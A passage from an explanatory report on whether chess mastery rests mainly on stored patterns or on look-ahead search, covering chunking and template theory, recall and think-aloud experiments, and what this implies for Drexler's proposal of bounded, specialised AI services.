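# Pattern recognition in human experts and what it implies for specialised AI

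## The question and its terms

Pattern recognition is one of psychologists' main explanations for expert skill. A chess grandmaster facing an unfamiliar position will often see a strong move within seconds, while a chess program may examine millions of positions before it outputs a move. On the usual account, grandmasters can examine far fewer because they have memorised tens of thousands of arrangements of pieces over years of practice, and when part of the board matches one of them, a plausible move comes to mind with little or no calculation. Psychologists explain in much the same way how fire commanders and other professionals act well under time pressure.

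This report addresses two questions. The first is whether elite skill consists mainly of stored patterns. If it does, that might matter for artificial intelligence, because a store of chess patterns helps with chess but not obviously with anything else. The second question is then whether a machine can be superhuman at a task without general cognition, meaning the ability to learn and reason across unrelated domains, including unfamiliar ones.

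Much of the evidence comes from chess. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) traces two separate lines of work on the game. In psychology, Adriaan de Groot studied how players perceive a position, come up with candidate moves and choose among them. William Chase and Herbert Simon then argued in 1973 that strong players perceive the board in chunks, groups of pieces that memory stores and recalls as one unit, and do not merely explore more possibilities. In computing, Claude Shannon had already divided the choice of a move into two tasks in 1950, looking ahead through possible continuations and scoring the resulting positions. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), computer scientists in the days of Turing and Shannon expected better chess programs to teach them how human thought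 worked.

### Recognition and search

Recognition means matching the present situation to a stored pattern, which brings an evaluation or an action to mind without step-by-step inference. Search, or look-ahead, means working out the consequences of possible actions several steps ahead before choosing one. A chess player who glances at a weakened king's position and thinks "attack there" is recognising, while one who thinks "if I take, she takes back, and then my rook is loose" is searching.

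The number of move sequences to search grows quickly. A typical middlegame position offers something like 30 legal moves, so two moves by each side give about 30⁴, or 810,000, sequences. Shannon described two ways of coping with this. His Type A program searches all continuations to a roughly uniform depth, while his Type B program follows only the promising ones. Type B therefore needs something like recognition to identify promising continuations before searching them.

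Chess engines are known for calculation, but they also make a quick judgement at the end of every line they search. No program can follow every line to the end of the game, so it has to stop somewhere and score the position it has reached. In older engines, programmers wrote the scoring rule by hand, counting a queen as about nine pawns, for example. Such a rule is a heuristic, meaning a quick rule or learned association that is usually right within its domain and that nobody derives afresh each time.

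Deliberate reasoning means working something out slowly and consciously, and a player's search is one kind. *Learning to Play* compares a chess program's scoring rule to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 1, which is fast, automatic thinking, and its look-ahead to System 2, which is slow and effortful. The comparison is useful but loose, because an engine's look-ahead is slow only in that it takes up most of the computing time, and there is no reason to think any of it is conscious.

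Both people and programs combine pattern recognition with look-ahead, so the question is how much each contributes to their skill, and the quality of their moves isn't enough to answer it. When Ciancarini and Pareschi sorted 84 groups of recent chess studies by the part of reasoning each one examined, they put pattern recognition and look-ahead in separate categories and did not count high move quality as evidence of look-ahead. A fast move doesn't prove that the player didn't look ahead, either, because a few seconds are enough for a short calculation. Even a single neural network can contain both processes. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports a chess network in which learned preferences override solutions that the network has computed by look-ahead.

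### What "a bag of heuristics" means

People who think a skill is mostly recognition sometimes call it "a bag of heuristics", meaning a large collection of quick rules with no single procedure behind them. Each rule covers only some cases and may be wrong in many of them, but the rules overlap enough that their combined output is usually right.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) examines how language models do sums. It sorts individual neurons (the small computing units of a network) by the rule that each appears to follow. Some respond when the result falls within a certain range, others when its digits fit a certain pattern. For 37 + 45, for example, one rule could favour answers in the eighties and another answers that end in 2. Together they would pick out 82 without carrying a digit. *What Makes Language Models Good-enough?* (2024) reports that language models also pick up shortcuts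 in tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. It leaves open how closely this resembles human reliance on heuristics.

In the debate about specialised AI, people use the phrase "bag of heuristics" in two ways. Sceptics use it to argue that a system running on such heuristics doesn't really understand its subject and will fail when a case falls outside them. Others find it reassuring, because if superhuman chess is a bag of chess heuristics, a superhuman chess player needs no ability to think about anything else. Both arguments assume that the heuristics are specific to their domain, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

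### Policy networks, value networks and ratings

Researchers can use neural networks to test the idea of recognition. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes until the outputs fit a set of examples. A policy network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move; training raises the probability of the moves that strong players, or a strong search, chose in similar positions. A value network takes a position and outputs the expected result of the game as a single number. These outputs correspond to the action and the evaluation that recognition brings to a player's mind.

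Programs usually combine such networks with search. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at Go, looked ahead using a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, as *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024) recounts. AlphaZero, a successor that also learned chess, searches roughly as follows. Starting from the current position, it follows promising moves, chosen using both the policy output and the results of earlier passes, until it reaches a position it hasn't examined. The network then estimates the value of that position, and the program uses this value to update its estimate for every move on the path. After many passes, it plays the move it has tried most often. A program can also skip the search and play the policy network's first choice, and researchers have built chess networks to play without any search.

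To say how much strength the search adds, one needs a scale. Chess uses the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here *d* is the player's rating minus the opponent's, a win counts 1 and a draw counts ½. If a player is rated 200 points above the opponent, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and the expected score per game is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. The formula therefore predicts 76 points from 100 games. That could be 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws.

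The formula uses only the differences between players' ratings. Adding 300 points to everyone in a pool would leave every prediction the same, so the absolute number means nothing outside the pool. A rating of 2900 on a website for fast games can't be compared directly with a 2900 from the international chess federation or a 2900 on a list of engines that play each other. But papers on chess networks often quote a rating from one pool next to a title, such as grandmaster, that players earn in another.

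### Narrow and general

Whether a skill runs on recognition or on search is one question. Whether the system that has the skill is narrow or general is another, and it's easy to slide from the first to the second. All four combinations exist, or come close enough to existing:

| | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| **Mostly recognition** | A chess policy network that plays its first choice | A person who follows a conversation as it wanders from subject to subject |
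| **Mostly search or other deliberate reasoning** | Stockfish | A person who works out whether to emigrate, and how |

Stockfish is one of the strongest chess engines in the world. It searches deeply and can do nothing but play chess. Language models belong somewhere on the right-hand side, though how far to the right is a matter of dispute. A model that answers at once sits nearer the top, and a "reasoning model", which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps first, sits nearer the bottom. (*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* argues that reasoning models do use a form of search, at least during training.)

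The table shows a problem with the simple version of the argument. Even if psychologists proved that grandmasters rely almost entirely on recognition, it wouldn't follow that a narrow machine could match experts in general, because some recognition is general. Following a conversation, for example, is fast and automatic, and it draws on nearly everything a person knows. In chess, narrow machines have been superhuman for decades, so the conclusion holds there whether or not grandmasters rely on recognition. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 using massive parallel search, and today's engines are far stronger.

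Studying how grandmasters think matters mostly because of what it implies for work outside games. A chess program has the complete rules, so it can work out the consequences of a move without knowing anything about the world. A fire commander working out the consequences of sending a crew into a basement needs knowledge of buildings, water pressure and frightened people. Deliberate reasoning in work like that may well draw on general cognition. If the commander's skill is mostly recognising familiar kinds of fire, the case is stronger that a machine could have that skill and little else.

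### Drexler's proposal

The engineer K. Eric Drexler based his picture of advanced AI on the idea that capable systems can be bounded. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Drexler (2019) proposed starting from services, which he defined as "tasks performed to serve a client", where the client may be a person or another program. An AI service in this sense translates a document or designs a part, and ends when that task is done. He objected to the habit of imagining superintelligence as a single agent that has its own goals and outperforms people at everything.

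Drexler's definition of general intelligence requires an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. He kept that ability but assigned it to a pool of AI systems that do research and development. When a client needs something that no existing service provides, these systems build a new one. The whole collection, which he called "comprehensive AI services", can then cover practically every task without any single service needing every competence.

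Drexler had several reasons to expect many bounded systems. One is the division of labour. Organic chemistry and financial management have little knowledge in common, so companies train different people for them, and Drexler saw the same advantages of specialisation in machine learning. Another is that optimising a machine for one job removes what other jobs would need, which is why a race car can't carry a busload of passengers. In the same way, if developers try to limit computation, a translation system tuned for quality and efficiency won't also be able to plan a vehicle's route. Drexler limited this argument to systems whose objective is bounded in time and scope and whose training penalises resource use and side effects.

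He also separated competence from learning. We would still call a brilliant scientist intelligent if a drug or an injury left them unable to form new long-term memories. People normally have both abilities, but an AI developer can train a system, freeze it and ship a copy that no longer learns. A chess grandmaster certainly used general intelligence to learn the game, by reading books, listening to coaches and thinking about past mistakes, but it remains an open question whether playing at that level still depends on it.

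In this picture, a bounded system can use broad knowledge to do a narrow task. Drexler's favourite example is translation. Doing it well requires knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives, but the system takes in text, gives back text and stops. He left open how many other tasks are like this.

The proposal gets weaker, though, if each service needs general intelligence. Optimisation removes only abilities the task doesn't need. Suppose that superhuman aircraft design required the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems of any kind. Developers who removed that ability would get worse aircraft. Each "design service" would therefore contain a general reasoner, and its narrowness would depend on the limits people put on it, such as which information it receives and how long it runs. Drexler suggests limits of that sort, as well as having independent systems check one another's work.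 But he could no longer count on off-task abilities being absent, which is a large part of what makes a bounded service attractive.

Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler revisited the report in light of large language models. He had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, but a single technology now translated, wrote code and answered medical questions. He took this as support for a different principle, "Generality facilitates specialization", by which developers start from a broad model and adapt it to a focused role. He also granted that general agents looked easier to achieve than he had thought, and that people would probably build them. Bounded services have arrived, but they are often built on broad models. That could be because the tasks need the breadth, or because it's cheaper to train one model and adapt it many times than to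 build each service from scratch.

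## Recalling a chess position after five seconds

The claim that grandmasters have memorised tens of thousands of patterns rests largely on a memory test. Adriaan de Groot devised it in the 1940s, after he listened to players thinking aloud and found that masters didn't search very differently from weaker players. He showed players a position from a master game for five seconds or less, hid it, and asked them to rebuild it on an empty board. *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) reports that his masters and grandmasters typically got 23 or 24 pieces out of 25 right, and recall dropped sharply below master level.

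When experimenters scatter the same pieces over the board at random, masters remember about as few of them as anyone else, so they don't simply have better memories. Short-term memory, which holds what a person is currently keeping in mind, has room for only a handful of items, and masters seem to have no more room than other people. Chase and Simon reasoned that each of a master's items must therefore contain more pieces. Someone who remembers 20 pieces with room for about five items must be storing four or five pieces in each.

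Recall scores also include some educated guessing. De Groot pointed out that a player could get more than 44% of the pieces right just by setting up the average master position. Beginners score well below that, presumably because they don't know what an average master position looks like.

### Where one chunk ends and the next begins

To identify individual chunks, Chase and Simon needed a way to tell where one ended and the next began. They tested only three people: a master, a Class A player (a strong club player) and a beginner.

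In the copying task, the player had the position on his left and an empty board in front of him. He copied the position as fast as he could, glancing across whenever he needed to, while a video camera recorded him. Chase and Simon assumed he would take in one chunk per glance. Pieces he put down without looking again usually followed each other within two seconds. When he looked again between pieces, the gap averaged 2.8 seconds for the master and 3.5 for the beginner.

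Chase and Simon used de Groot's recall task, with five seconds of viewing. There were no glances to count in this task, so they used the pauses between pieces to identify chunks. They counted pieces placed less than two seconds apart as part of the same chunk and took a longer pause as the start of a new one.

A long pause could mean many things, so they checked whether it really marked the boundary between chunks by looking at how the pieces were related. For each pair of pieces placed consecutively, they noted whether one attacked or defended the other, whether they stood on adjacent squares, and whether they shared a colour or a type. Pairs within a chunk tended to have several of these relations, while pairs separated by a long pause were related about as often as two pieces picked from the board at random. The mix of relations between pieces placed after a single glance in the copying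 task also correlated at 0.89 with the mix between pieces separated by short pauses in the recall task, so the two methods identified much the same groups. Most of the master's chunks were ordinary: chains of pawns, a castled king with its pawns, or pieces of one colour standing together, such as a pair of rooks.

On real middlegame positions with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly at the first attempt, the Class A player eight and the beginner four. On random positions, playing strength made no difference, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real ones.

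Sixteen is far fewer than de Groot's 23 or 24. Chase and Simon suspected that their choice of positions was the reason, because some came from the middle of an exchange of pieces and the master had complained that he couldn't get the "sense" of those. They tried nine new positions without exchanges in progress, and the scores rose to 81%, 49% and 33%. The master recognised the actual game in four of the nine, each time within a second, but he recalled only slightly more of the pieces in those four (83%) than in the rest (79%). His recall evidently depended far more on knowing the kinds of arrangement that occur in chess than on knowing the particular game.

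Three players are too few to support a firm conclusion, but later studies found the same gap. Gobet and Simon tested 26 players on a computer screen in *Expert Chess Memory* (1998). Gobet and Clarkson tested twelve in *Chunks in expert memory*, including four novices who could play but had no rating.

| Study | Players | Game positions | Random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gobet and Simon | 5 masters | 92.0% | 19.0% |
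| | 9 experts | 57.1% | 13.8% |
| | 12 Class A players | 32.2% | 12.4% |
| Gobet and Clarkson | 4 masters | 70.0% | 22.3% |
| | 4 Class B players | 45.0% | 16.9% |
| | 4 novices | 17.0% | 14.4% |

The two groups of masters differ partly because they weren't equally strong. Gobet and Clarkson's masters had British ratings equivalent to an average of about 2216 Elo, while those in the 1998 study averaged 2453 on the Swiss list.

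Masters are also remarkably quick. Gobet and Simon, in *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, varied the viewing time from one second to sixty and fitted each group's recall with the curve

P = 100 − B·e^(−c(t−1))

Here *P* is the percentage of pieces recalled and *t* is the viewing time in seconds. The player recalls 100 − *B* per cent after one second, and *c* is the rate at which he picks up the remaining pieces. For masters, 100 − *B* was about 71 and *c* was 0.435, compared with 25 and 0.033 for Class A players. By this formula, a Class A player needs about 30 seconds to recall what a master recalls after one. The curve fits the masters' individual scores only loosely, but the size of the difference isn't in doubt. One second also leaves very little time to work anything out.

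### From a pattern to a move

Chase and Simon explained this with what psychologists now call chunking theory. Over years of practice, a player stores patterns of pieces, called chunks, in long-term memory and indexes them with a discrimination net. This is a branching series of tests, like the keys botanists use to identify plants. One test might be whether there is a king on g1, followed by whether there are pawns on f2 and g2. Each result determines the next test, until the player reaches a stored pattern. When the player looks at a new position, groups of pieces pass through the net quickly and without conscious effort.

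Short-term memory holds only a pointer to each chunk, which is itself stored in long-term memory. To rebuild the position, the player follows one pointer and recalls that chunk's pieces in quick succession. Moving to the next pointer takes longer, so pauses mark the boundaries between chunks.

A chunk can also bring a move to mind. Suppose a player recognises the opponent's castled king behind three unmoved pawns, with no rook guarding the back row. A check along that row is worth considering because the king may have nowhere to go. The player then imagines the move, and the changed position goes through the net, where new patterns suggest what might come next. The theory therefore allows for search, because the player can look ahead by repeating this process.

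Simon and K. J. Gilmartin wrote a program, MAPP, that learned chunks and then did the recall task about as well as a Class A player. Gobet and Simon report that they extrapolated from its results to estimate that expertise would take between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks. Most later writers quote only the figure of 50,000, which would make a master's stock of patterns about as large as an educated person's vocabulary.

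The range is wide because recall improves slowly as the number of stored patterns grows. The later program CHREST recalled about 44% of a game position after one second with 10,000 patterns, and about 55% with 300,000, a gain of eleven percentage points from thirty times as many patterns. At that rate, an error of five points in measuring a master's recall would change the estimated number of chunks by a factor of nearly five. The figure of 50,000 is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate at best.

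It is easy to work out how long so many chunks would take to store. Estimates from experiments on verbal learning put the time for a new chunk at about 8 to 10 seconds:

50,000 × 8 s = 400,000 s ≈ 111 hours

50,000 × 10 s = 500,000 s ≈ 139 hours

Storing even 100,000 chunks at 10 seconds each would take only 278 hours. Chess players need nearly a decade to reach professional level. Ten years at three hours a day is about 11,000 hours, so storing the chunks would account for only about 2.5% of the time.

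The two figures are consistent. Storing a pattern that is already in front of you takes eight seconds, but that figure doesn't account for coming across the pattern, forgetting it, or learning how to respond to it. Still, at eight seconds each, the number of chunks alone can't explain why mastery takes so long.

### What the first version couldn't explain

The original theory conflicted with some of its own data. If strong and weak players have equally large short-term memories, they should recall the same number of chunks, and only the size of the chunks should differ. But in 1973 the master recalled 7.7 chunks per middlegame position and the beginner 5.3.

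The theory's problems grew when psychologists gave players another task between seeing a position and rebuilding it. This should have pushed the pointers out of short-term memory, but players forgot very little. They must have stored something in long-term memory, yet under the theory they didn't have time, because storing seven new chunks at 8 seconds each would take 56 seconds and the players had five.

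Masters could also look at several positions one after another and then recall them, and had difficulty only beyond four or five boards. Five boards at seven chunks each would be 35 chunks, several times what short-term memory can hold.

Strong players recall random positions slightly better than weak players do. The difference was too small to be statistically reliable in the two studies in the table, but it recurs across studies, and in *Five Seconds or Sixty?* it was reliable even for viewing times of ten seconds or less. This contradicts what Chase and Simon found with their three players, but it only slightly weakens the idea of chunks, because a player who knows more patterns is more likely to spot a familiar pair or trio of pieces that has arisen by chance. It is a bigger problem for the view that masters remember a position by its general type, such as the opening it came from, because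 a random position has no type.

### Templates

Fernand Gobet, a psychologist and chess player rated about 2400, worked with Simon to repair the chunking theory. In their template theory, a chunk that a player sees very often develops into a template, with a core of fixed pieces and slots for the details that vary. A template takes a long time to form, but a player can then fill a slot in about a quarter of a second, so the template works as extra short-term memory for positions of a familiar type.

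CHREST is a program that implements the theory. It moves a simulated eye around the board, and at each stop it runs the pieces up to two squares away through its discrimination net. If they match a chunk, CHREST puts a pointer to it in a short-term memory with three places, or in a slot of a template it has already recognised. It always keeps the largest chunk it has found so far. Adding a detail to an existing chunk takes 2 simulated seconds and creating a new chunk takes 8, so in five seconds CHREST can recognise chunks and fill slots but cannot create a new chunk.

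One template that CHREST learned from master games has a core of 13 pieces: nine pawns, and a bishop and a knight on each side. In the example Gobet and Simon give, its slots add the squares of five more, including the white king on g1. The program can then put back 18 pieces from a single pointer. According to the theory, interference causes only a small loss because a distracted player who has such a template needs to remember only one pointer. To recall several boards, the player needs only one or two pointers for each.

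To compare the program with people, Gobet and Simon gave it nets of 500, 10,000 and 300,000 chunks, to stand for Class A players, experts and masters. They chose these sizes because they roughly matched the human groups' recall after five seconds, so agreement at that viewing time doesn't test the program. Agreement at other viewing times is better evidence, and it was generally good. When they switched the slots off, the largest net's recall after ten seconds fell from 84% of the pieces to 64.5%. Human masters recalled between about 85% and more than 96% after the same time.

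The "master" net was three times as large as the top of Simon and Gilmartin's range, yet it still recalled about 8% less than real masters after five seconds. Gobet and Simon acknowledged that they had no strong independent evidence of how large a master's net is.

Templates also help explain why it takes so many years to become a master. In an earlier paper, *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, Gobet and Simon (1996) guessed that a template takes hours to learn and that masters have several thousand. If a master learned 3,000 templates at one to three hours each, that would take 3,000 to 9,000 hours, which is about the right order of magnitude for a decade of serious study. Both the number of templates and the time needed to learn each one are guesses, so this agreement is only weak evidence for the theory.

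### One position, two accounts

Take a middlegame position with 25 pieces, and suppose that a master recalls all of them. Under the original theory, he might store it as seven chunks:

- White's castled king with three pawns (4 pieces)
- White's queen and two rooks (3)
- two white centre pawns with a bishop and a knight behind them (4)
- two white pawns on the queen's side (2)
- Black's castled king with three pawns and a bishop (5)
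- Black's queen and two rooks (3)
- a chain of three black pawns with a knight (4)

That uses seven places in short-term memory, and no chunk has more than five pieces.

Under template theory, the master recognises a type of position that he has seen hundreds of times. White's king position, White's centre and the black pawn chain with its knight form the template's 12-piece core. Black's queen and rooks fill three slots, which takes about three-quarters of a second and brings the template to 15 pieces. Black's king position is a second chunk of five pieces, and White's queen and rooks, with the two pawns in front of them, are a third. The total is again 25 pieces, but they take up only three places.

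The two accounts predict different pauses, so they can be tested. In the 1998 study, the masters' largest chunk was typically about 17 pieces, compared with five for Chase and Simon's master in 1973. Gobet and Simon thought the difference might arise because people in the 1973 study picked up real chessmen, and nobody can hold more than a few at a time. If a player has to stop and fetch more pieces halfway through a large chunk, that chunk counts as two under the two-second rule.

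Gobet and Clarkson tested this by having the same twelve players reconstruct positions both on a screen and on a real board. On the screen, the masters' largest chunks averaged 14.8 pieces, and players at every level recalled fewer than three chunks per position. On the real board, the masters' largest chunks averaged 7.5 pieces, and masters and Class B players recalled between four and five chunks on game positions. The players recalled the same percentage of pieces in both versions, which suggests that their memories were the same and only the pauses differed.

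This is fairly good evidence for templates, but some questions remain. The count of "fewer than three" leaves out pieces that players placed singly, on the grounds that many of these are guesses. Including them raises the count for game positions in the 1998 study to about four. Gobet and Clarkson also acknowledge that a player might place several small chunks so quickly that they look like one large one. When they asked their players to circle the groups they saw in each position, the circles held about four pieces on average, and the masters' circles were no bigger than the novices'. The players were getting bored by then and the instructions were vague, so the result may mean little. It may also mean that the groups people notice are the small ones described in 1973, even if they place several at a time.

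### Holding's objections

The psychologist Dennis Holding was the theory's most persistent critic. He doubted that chunks could explain chess skill as Chase and Simon had proposed, and thought it depended much more on search and evaluation.

Holding pointed out that most of the chunks Chase and Simon found in 1973 consist largely of pawns, and argued that pawns don't suggest many moves. Gobet and Simon replied that chess players would disagree. Whole books explain how to play particular pawn structures, because the pawns determine which squares are good for the other pieces. Holding also thought that a group of four or five pieces was too small to tell a player much. Gobet and Simon partly agreed, and answered that masters' chunks are larger than Chase and Simon had measured.

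The theory applies recognition again at each step of looking ahead, so critics misread it when they also objected that recognition could at best suggest the first move. An experiment by Holding and a colleague is harder to dismiss. They gave random positions to players rated from 1000 to 2200. The stronger players remembered the positions no better than the weaker ones, but were better at finding good moves in them. If players choose moves by recognising chunks, this advantage is hard to explain, because random positions contain hardly any chunks.

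Gobet and Simon answered that familiar patterns may appear a few moves later, as the player looks ahead, and that a memory test on the current position would miss them. That could well be true. But if recall of a position doesn't reveal the patterns that matter for playing it, recall tests are weaker evidence about skill in general, including when their results support the theory.

Holding also disputed the number, arguing that about 2,500 chunks would be enough if each chunk recorded where pieces stand relative to one another but not where they are on the board. A castled king behind three pawns would then be one chunk for either colour and on either side of the board. If chunks are tied to particular squares, the player needs a separate one for each case.

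Gobet and Simon used mirror images to test whether players' chunks record only the relations between pieces or also the squares they stand on. They flipped some positions top to bottom, which in effect swaps White's arrangement with Black's. They flipped others left to right, which moves a king castled on the usual side to the other side, and some both ways. A flip preserves every attack and defence, so if chunks record only relations, players should recall all the versions equally well. If chunks are tied to squares, the left-to-right flip should hurt recall most, because it produces positions that rarely occur in real games.

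They tried it first on a simplified version of CHREST, whose chunks were all tied to squares. It recalled 65.4% of normal positions, 63.2% of those flipped top to bottom, 53.3% of those flipped left to right and 52.5% of those flipped both ways. Then they tested 25 players, none of whom reported noticing what had been done to the boards:

| Players | Normal or flipped top to bottom | Flipped left to right or both ways |
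|---|---|---|
| Masters | 77.3% | 62.9% |
| Experts | 49.7% | 38.6% |
| Class A players | 34.5% | 27.5% |

Flipping the positions left to right lowered the players' recall by about 10 percentage points on average, compared with about 11 for the program. Other work by the psychologist Pertti Saariluoma also suggests that recall depends on where patterns appear on the board. When he swapped two quarters of a board, players recalled the moved quarters very badly. But they recalled a board assembled from quarters of four different games about as well as a real position, provided each quarter stayed in its proper place.

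So chunks do seem to be tied to squares, at least in large part, and Holding's reason for the lower number fails. Gobet and Simon also took the result as support for 50,000 chunks, which is less convincing. In their own simulation, the loss from flipping grew only until the net had about 2,500 chunks, then stayed level up to 70,000, so we can't infer from a loss of this size whether a master has a few thousand chunks or many times more. Masters also kept about four-fifths of their recall on the flipped boards, far more than they manage on random ones. Gobet and Simon had deliberately set two extreme views against each other, and they allowed that players may store some patterns both ways.

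### Other theories of expert memory

Two other theories compete with template theory. K. Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed that experts develop "long-term working memory", trained ways of storing new information directly in long-term memory and retrieving it quickly. For chess, they suggested that the player has a memory structure corresponding to the 64 squares, to which he can attach pieces or groups of pieces. Gobet and Simon objected that a master with such a structure could attach each piece to its square even in a random position, and so would remember random positions far better than masters do. They also complained that the theory doesn't specify times and capacities, so its predictions are often unclear.

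Kim Vicente and JoAnne Wang's constraint attunement theory explains expert recall by the structure of the material. Chess positions have structure because players are trying to win, and experts become sensitive to the parts of that structure that matter for the goal. A random position has no such structure, so experts lose their advantage. The theory predicts when expertise will help, but Vicente and Wang deliberately left out how memory works internally, so it does not address the size or number of chunks.

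Template theory is the only one of the three that makes exact predictions about chunks, and most of them have been correct. But Gobet, Simon and their colleagues developed the theory, built the program and ran most of the tests described here, and their comparisons naturally use the measurements their theory is about.

### Recall is not play

All these experiments measure how well people remember positions, but players don't need to remember the position during a game because they can see the board. The results help explain skill only if players choose moves using the same chunks they use to rebuild a board. That is plausible, since masters are better at both tasks and neither ability comes from a better general memory. But people who play chess for years will remember positions well even if that memory does little for their play.

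Training studies can separate recalling positions from choosing moves, because the experimenter can teach recall alone. Gobet and S. Jackson trained two novices over fifteen sessions to memorise positions on a computer. Gobet and Clarkson report that the novices never recalled more than three chunks on average, as template theory predicts for players at any level. So the limit on chunks applies to beginners as well as masters. But memorising where pieces stand doesn't teach anyone which move to play, so a novice could in principle spend years learning as many patterns as a master without associating a move with any of them.

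CHREST is already close to that condition. With its largest net, it rebuilds positions almost as well as a master does. Yet its discrimination net tests only which piece stands on which square, not threats or plans, and in these simulations CHREST never has to choose a move.

The recall experiments make a strong case that masters have a very large store of chess patterns and can reach it within a second or so. They can't show how much of a master's playing strength comes from that store, because the participants didn't have to find good moves. In the mirror-image paper, Gobet and Simon acknowledged that many different patterns might call for the same general response, such as an attack on the king, and that exploring this would take tasks other than recall.

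## How far ahead players look: think-aloud protocols and four-in-a-row

A more direct way to study how players choose moves is to have them think aloud as they do it. In *Thought and Choice in Chess*, De Groot (1978) describes sessions he ran between 1938 and 1943, when he was a psychology student in Amsterdam and an active international player. He showed each player an unfamiliar position from a real game, asked the player to choose a move as if in a tournament, and wrote down what the player said. His subjects ranged from club players to grandmasters and included two world champions, Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe.

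De Groot divided the process into four phases. In the orientation phase, the player takes in the position and forms general ideas about what to do. In the exploration phase, he tries out sample lines of play, and by the end he has typically narrowed the serious candidates to two, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. He examines those more deeply in the investigation phase, then goes back over the argument for his preferred move in the proof phase. According to ChessBase's *Adriaan de Groot, chess psychologist (1914–2006)*, De Groot's most startling result was that grandmasters did most of the work of finding a good move in the first few seconds. That is a strong interpretation, since his grandmasters spent nearly ten minutes on the position he used most.

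Masters found better moves, as he had expected, but contrary to his expectations they didn't calculate further ahead. Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, compares five grandmasters with five experts who were roughly 400 Elo points weaker. On a scale from 0 for a losing move to 5 for the winning one, the grandmasters' moves averaged 4.8 and the experts' 2.6. Yet the grandmasters mentioned an average of only 35 positions while looking ahead, compared with 31 for the experts. Their deepest lines averaged 6.8 plies (a ply is one move by one side), against 6.6 for the experts, and their average depth was 5.4 plies, against 4.8.

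Holding, a critic of chunking theory, rightly objected that such a small sample could have missed a real difference. Grandmasters searched 0.6 plies deeper than experts on average, but the standard error, estimated from the spread within each group, is about 0.7. The data are therefore compatible with anything from grandmasters searching one ply less deeply than experts to searching two plies deeper.

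### Deeper lines, but not more of them

Later studies found that stronger players do look somewhat further ahead. Neil Charness tested players rated from 1284 to 2004 in 1981, and average depth rose by about half a ply for every 200 Elo points. Gobet gave de Groot's favourite position to 48 Swiss players, with up to 30 minutes to choose a move:

| Players (12 per group) | Quality of move | First moves considered | Positions mentioned | Average depth (plies) | Deepest line (plies) |
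|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masters | 4.6 | 3.2 | 58.0 | 5.0 | 9.1 |
| Experts | 3.3 | 4.8 | 58.3 | 4.6 | 8.9 |
| Class A | 2.3 | 6.5 | 56.8 | 3.7 | 9.0 |
| Class B | 2.5 | 4.8 | 33.9 | 2.9 | 6.1 |

Average depth rose by about 0.6 plies per 200 rating points, close to what Charness had found. At that rate, de Groot's grandmasters should have searched a little over one ply deeper than his experts, a difference his data can't rule out. But the masters didn't look at more positions than the experts or the Class A players. They considered fewer first moves than the weaker players and tended to go back over the same one several times in a row.

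Looking further ahead on other moves doesn't lead a player to a winning first move he hasn't considered. One of Gobet's experts, rated 2001, was given a position where the winning move was to capture on d5 with a bishop. In 13 minutes he mentioned 52 positions, tried eight different first moves and at times looked nine plies ahead. He twice considered capturing on d5 with a knight, but never considered starting with the bishop capture, and finally played a pawn move that scored 1 out of 5.

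The deepest line in the study, 23 plies, came from a Class A player. Gobet suspects the player couldn't judge the positions he was imagining, so he didn't know when to stop and had to go on until he reached a very simple endgame.

Average depth accounted for about 19% of the variation in move quality. Elo rating accounted for 29.2%, and still accounted for 17.6% after Gobet controlled for depth and the number of positions searched. So most of the higher-rated players' advantage didn't come from searching more, at least as he measured search. Recognition may account for some of what search didn't explain, but he didn't measure it directly.

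The choice of position also affects how far players search. In this one, a player with enough knowledge could see that White was winning without searching more than nine plies, so masters may have had no reason to look further. Campitelli and Gobet (2004), in *Adaptive expert decision making*, used more complex positions and found that skill strongly affected the depth and speed of search and the number of positions searched. Their strong masters sometimes reached values ten times as high as those in earlier studies. They concluded that researchers had vastly underestimated how much experts can search, and that players switch between search and quick judgement to suit the task.

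Connors, Burns and Campitelli (2011), in *Expertise in complex decision making*, repeated de Groot's procedure with two positions. They tested six grandmasters, five international masters, six experts and five Class A players. The grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the experts and Class A players, and both sets of players searched much faster than those in earlier studies. The researchers still took their findings to support de Groot's overall conclusions.

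Search may even decline among the strongest players. When Pertti Saariluoma gave players ten minutes for tactical positions, masters rated around 2200 searched 52 positions on average, to an average depth of 5.1 moves. The international master and grandmaster in his study searched only 23, to a depth of 3.6.

Gobet explains these mixed results by saying that recognition affects search in two opposite ways. A familiar pattern brings moves to mind quickly, sometimes several in sequence, which makes it easier to look further ahead. But a pattern can also bring an evaluation to mind, and a player who already knows that a position is good for White can stop searching. Gobet suggests that improving players learn the moves first and the evaluations later, so search increases with skill at first and then falls.

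This is plausible, but it makes depth of search a poor test of the theory, because recognition could explain the result whether masters searched more than other players, less, or about the same amount. A more basic weakness of think-aloud studies is that they count only what players put into words. A master who runs through a familiar exchange in a second may mention only the position at the end.

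### A model of a four-in-a-row player

Another approach is to infer from people's moves how far they looked ahead. This is difficult in chess because nobody has a good model of how an individual player chooses moves. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler game. Two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row, in any direction, wins. The rules take a minute to learn, but the game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions.

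Their model of a player combines a quick scoring rule with search. The scoring rule looks for five features. One is how close each side's pieces are to the centre, and the others are patterns:

- two adjacent pieces with room to become four in a row
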